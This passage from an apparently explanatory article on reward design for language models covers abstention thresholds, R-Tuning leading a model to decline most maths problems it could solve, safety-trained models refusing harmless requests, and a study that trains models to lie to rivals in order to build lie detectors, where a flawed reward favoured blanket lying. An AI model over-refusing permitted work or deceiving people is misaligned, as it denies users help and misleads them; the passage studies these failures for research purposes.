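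When the confidence threshold rose from 0.83 to 0.91, the RLCR model declined to answer on about another 41% of all attempts. The withheld answers had been right about 92% of the time, slightly above the break-even probability of 0.91, so they were worth giving on average, but the model had stated too little confidence in them. The comparison somewhat favours direct training, which used a different model for each penalty. The researchers also used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep and to report results.

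Direct training doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Mohamadi and colleagues list five logic puzzles that the model trained at L = 10 was especially reluctant to answer.

| Puzzle | Solved by the model trained at L = 0 | Declined by the model trained at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 100% |

If the second model could have solved the puzzles as reliably as the first, it was too cautious on puzzles 1 to 3. On puzzles 4 and 5, the chance of success was below 0.91, so declining was correct.

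A model can also learn to decline too often when training doesn't penalise wrong answers. R-Tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, using "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model failed in every trial. Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning to a model on CRAG and then tested it on school mathematics. It declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, although it had solved 83.0% before R-Tuning. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

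Poor calibration may not fully explain the R-Tuning result. Imitation training without any "I don't know" answers also cut the model's mathematics score, to 16.3%. The R-Tuning model may have lost much of its skill too, which would make some of its refusals sensible given its reduced ability.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training creates a similar choice between answering and refusing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. The uncertainty here is about whether the request is harmful, so a model that judges the correctness of its own answers very well can still refuse too often.

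Suppose that helping with a harmless request earns 1, helping with a harmful one loses 49 and refusing earns 0. The model should then help only if the request is more than 98% likely to be harmless. If 97% of the requests that look a certain way are harmless and the model can't tell which, refusing them all maximises expected reward. If the wording makes clear which ones are harmless and the model still refuses them, it is failing to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, and lowering the penalty would be the wrong remedy. Training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones addresses this failure more directly.

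Designers can also penalise refusals of requests that they have labelled harmless. With a charge of c for each, helping is worthwhile when the chance that the request is harmless is above

$$\frac{L}{1+L+c}$$

At L = 49, a charge of 1 for refusing lowers this threshold from 0.98 to about 0.96, so the model would help with the requests that are 97% likely to be harmless. Like the charge for holding, this charge should reflect only the real harm a refusal does beyond the lost benefit of helping.

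### Calculating the value of simple policies before training

A reward can also favour a simple policy that ignores the distinction the designers want the model to learn. Jayabahu (2026) describes such a case in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. To study lie detectors, he needed models that would tell an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and lie about it to a rival.

The original reward was +1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −2 for one to a rival, while a false answer earned −1 with an ally and +1.5 with a rival. A corrected version gave +1 for the right behaviour toward either and −2 for the wrong behaviour. The table shows the average reward of four policies when allies and rivals are equally common and 0s and 1s are too.

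| Policy | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Always lies | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Tells allies the truth and gives rivals the same answer every time | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| Tells allies the truth and lies to rivals | +1.25 | +1.00 |

Under the original reward, Qwen2.5-14B first gave truthful answers to everyone and later gave false answers to everyone. Under the corrected reward, it answered truthfully to allies 99.4% of the time and falsely to rivals 99.6% of the time.

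The failure had possible causes besides the original reward, and Jayabahu doesn't claim otherwise. Gemma-2-9B learned the intended policy under the original reward in all three training runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer every time, but Llama learned the intended policy after a change to its update and batch sizes. The corrected reward still gives +0.25 for that fixed answer to rivals, so a model could get stuck on it too.

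A designer can calculate these averages in a few minutes before training starts. If a simple policy has a positive value, the designer should either correct the reward or test specifically for that policy, because overall scores can hide it. For example, a model that always gives rivals the same answer says something false half the time, so its overall score looks like that of a model that has partly learned to lie. Separating the results by the value of the bit shows the difference.

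For a model that may decline questions, the two simplest policies are to decline everything and to answer everything. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty answered about 84% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly. At that accuracy, answering everything scores worse than declining everything once the penalty L exceeds about 5.2. This is consistent with the temporary collapse at L = 10 and the reported lasting one at L = 20. The threshold is lower for a model early in training, which makes more mistakes.
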